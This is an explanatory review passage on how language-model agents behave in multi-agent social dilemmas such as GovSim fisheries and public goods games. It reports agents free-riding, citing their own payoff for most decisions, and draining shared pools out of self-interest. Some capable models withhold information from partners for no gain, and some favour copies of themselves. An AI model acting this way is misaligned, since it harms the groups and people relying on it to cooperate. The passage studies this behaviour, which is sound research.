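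Extended reasoning also helped in Rehm's harshest fishery, where the lake's capacity shrank to 56 tons and could no longer feed five agents. Among groups with laws, it raised the share that finished without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The eleven groups that succeeded with extended reasoning had all removed members by law. Agents without extended reasoning often proposed such laws too, but almost always voted them down.

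### Miscalculation, distrust and free-riding

In 2024, miscalculation was a plausible explanation for collapse. Piatti and colleagues separately tested the models on skills that GovSim requires, such as working out the sustainable limit, and the models with higher scores also sustained the resource for longer. When a model had to choose a catch without discussion, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. However, larger models tend to be better at most tasks, so the link between test scores and survival doesn't prove that poor calculation caused the collapses.

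Borah's experiments make miscalculation a less convincing explanation for collapse in newer models. In the game with four equal agents, GPT-5 took as much as the pool could sustain over the twelve rounds. Borah then changed the rules so that three "peasants" chose first and a "king" could take anything that remained. The pool regrew as before, but with GPT-5 it always collapsed, lasting 3.8 rounds on average. Across eleven models, pools collapsed sooner when the king took a larger share, which suggests that self-interest caused the collapses.

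Some kings were selfish in a more far-sighted way. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs that avoided collapse, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last one.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see in four repeated dilemmas. Games ran for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B never cooperated when it could see no past rounds. It cooperated 75 per cent of the time when it saw the last two rounds, but only 4 per cent when it saw the last 80. Cooperation declined with longer memories in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed high in the other ten.

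To test whether the length of the record or its content caused the decline, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in a trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The agents became much more cooperative, although the record was just as long. A long record continues to show agents old defections, and each one can provoke another. Removing the written reasoning usually reduced the decline, perhaps because agents that reason at length also list more past defections.

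As the record grew, words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, but suspicious words such as "betray" didn't become more common. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents stopped thinking about future cooperation rather than becoming distrustful. To test this, they trained one of the affected models, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation in that game rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent, and it also rose in the three games not used in training. Since 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation, the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead.

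Evidence for deliberate free-riding comes mainly from the reasons the agents write for their decisions. In the single games of Tewolde and colleagues, the agents hardly ever mentioned trust or the welfare of the group. In the public goods game, they cited their own payoff to justify about 90 per cent of their decisions. Written reasons may not be what caused a decision, but here they match the behaviour.

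These three explanations don't cover every failure. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave agents a task in which they lost nothing by helping, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. The researchers then automated one side of the communication to separate a lack of cooperation from a lack of skill. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, which neither temptation nor a selfish objective can explain.

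### Prompts and familiar games

In all these experiments, the researchers write the agents' goals, so a model may defect only because its prompt tells it to maximise its own points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues instead described only the rules, and most o1-mini agents still became free-riders. Free-riding doesn't require an explicit selfish goal, at least in that model.

Small changes in wording can still have large effects. When Rehm held a vote on a law that would remove the voter from the group, the share of votes in favour ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent, depending on which single sentence was added to the prompt. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a dilemma as sharing between friends instead of as business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points with the same payoffs. This estimate comes from reconstructed results of earlier studies.

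The language of the prompt also affects cooperation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation in a public goods game often fell faster when the instructions were in Vietnamese than in English.

Changing an agent's objective through its prompt has much less predictable effects than changing the reward in a learning rule. A low survival rate is therefore a property of the model and its prompt together.

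A second objection is that models may recognise these games from textbooks and repeat the standard answer. Li and Shirado tried to prevent this by telling the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would be repeated. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that its frequent appearance in training data may be one reason.

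GovSim's three stories use identical arithmetic, yet models did better in the fishery than on the pasture or the river. This may be because overfishing is a more familiar example, but Piatti and colleagues point out that the fishery also involves only one quantity, while the other stories connect two, such as sheep and grass. The comparison therefore can't show whether the models did better because the fishery was more familiar or because it was easier. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a less familiar setting, an energy reserve, where agents had no well-known story to imitate and failed under scarcity.

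### What predicting the others adds

Wang and Zhang's proposal to replace reactive agents with predictive ones has a fairly direct test in Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*. They removed the discussion from GovSim and gave all five agents the same model, Qwen3.5. Only the instructions on how to reason differed. The table shows how much of the twelve months the resource lasted on average, in per cent:

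| Method | What the agent does before choosing | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | looks for the most useful action | 47 | 21 | 12 | 27 |
| ProAgent | infers the others' intentions | 29 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Classic theory of mind | predicts the others' next actions | 63 | 20 | 14 | 32 |
| HypMinds | tests hypotheses about the others' strategies | 81 | 36 | 23 | 47 |
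| Theory of Scene | works out a division and takes its own share | 99 | 72 | 85 | 85 |

ReAct doesn't model the other agents. Of the three predictive methods, one did worse than ReAct, one slightly better and one clearly better. None came close to Theory of Scene, in which each agent asks whether the group must divide the resource, works out the shares and takes the one that matches its label. Another method that makes no predictions, and rejects any choice that rests on an arbitrary convention, reached 59 per cent and also beat all three predictive methods.

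Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. All five agents reason this way, and the resource collapses. A more accurate forecast wouldn't help, since each agent is already right that the others are about to take too much.

The comparison favours Theory of Scene, because its instructions come close to giving the solution. Yuan and colleagues therefore added the same instructions about roles and tasks to the classic predictive method. The resource then lasted 39 per cent of the time, up from 32. The agents still chose their catch in response to their predictions, so knowing about a fair division had little effect on what they did.

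An agent that forecasts the others' catch treats it as something its own choice can't change in the current month. An agent that universalises asks what would happen if all five took the same amount, and on a full lake this implies taking 10 tons. This reasoning has some justification when the agents are copies of one model, because they are likely to reach the same conclusion.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested this in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by telling models how similar their partner was to them. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, always cooperated at 100 per cent, and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. They took the similarity into account in their written reasoning, and more reasoning effort brought their choices closer to what a formal model of such situations recommends.

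This kind of restraint is risky when the agents are not alike. An agent that takes only 10 tons because it assumes everyone will do the same leaves more fish for a newcomer that takes more.
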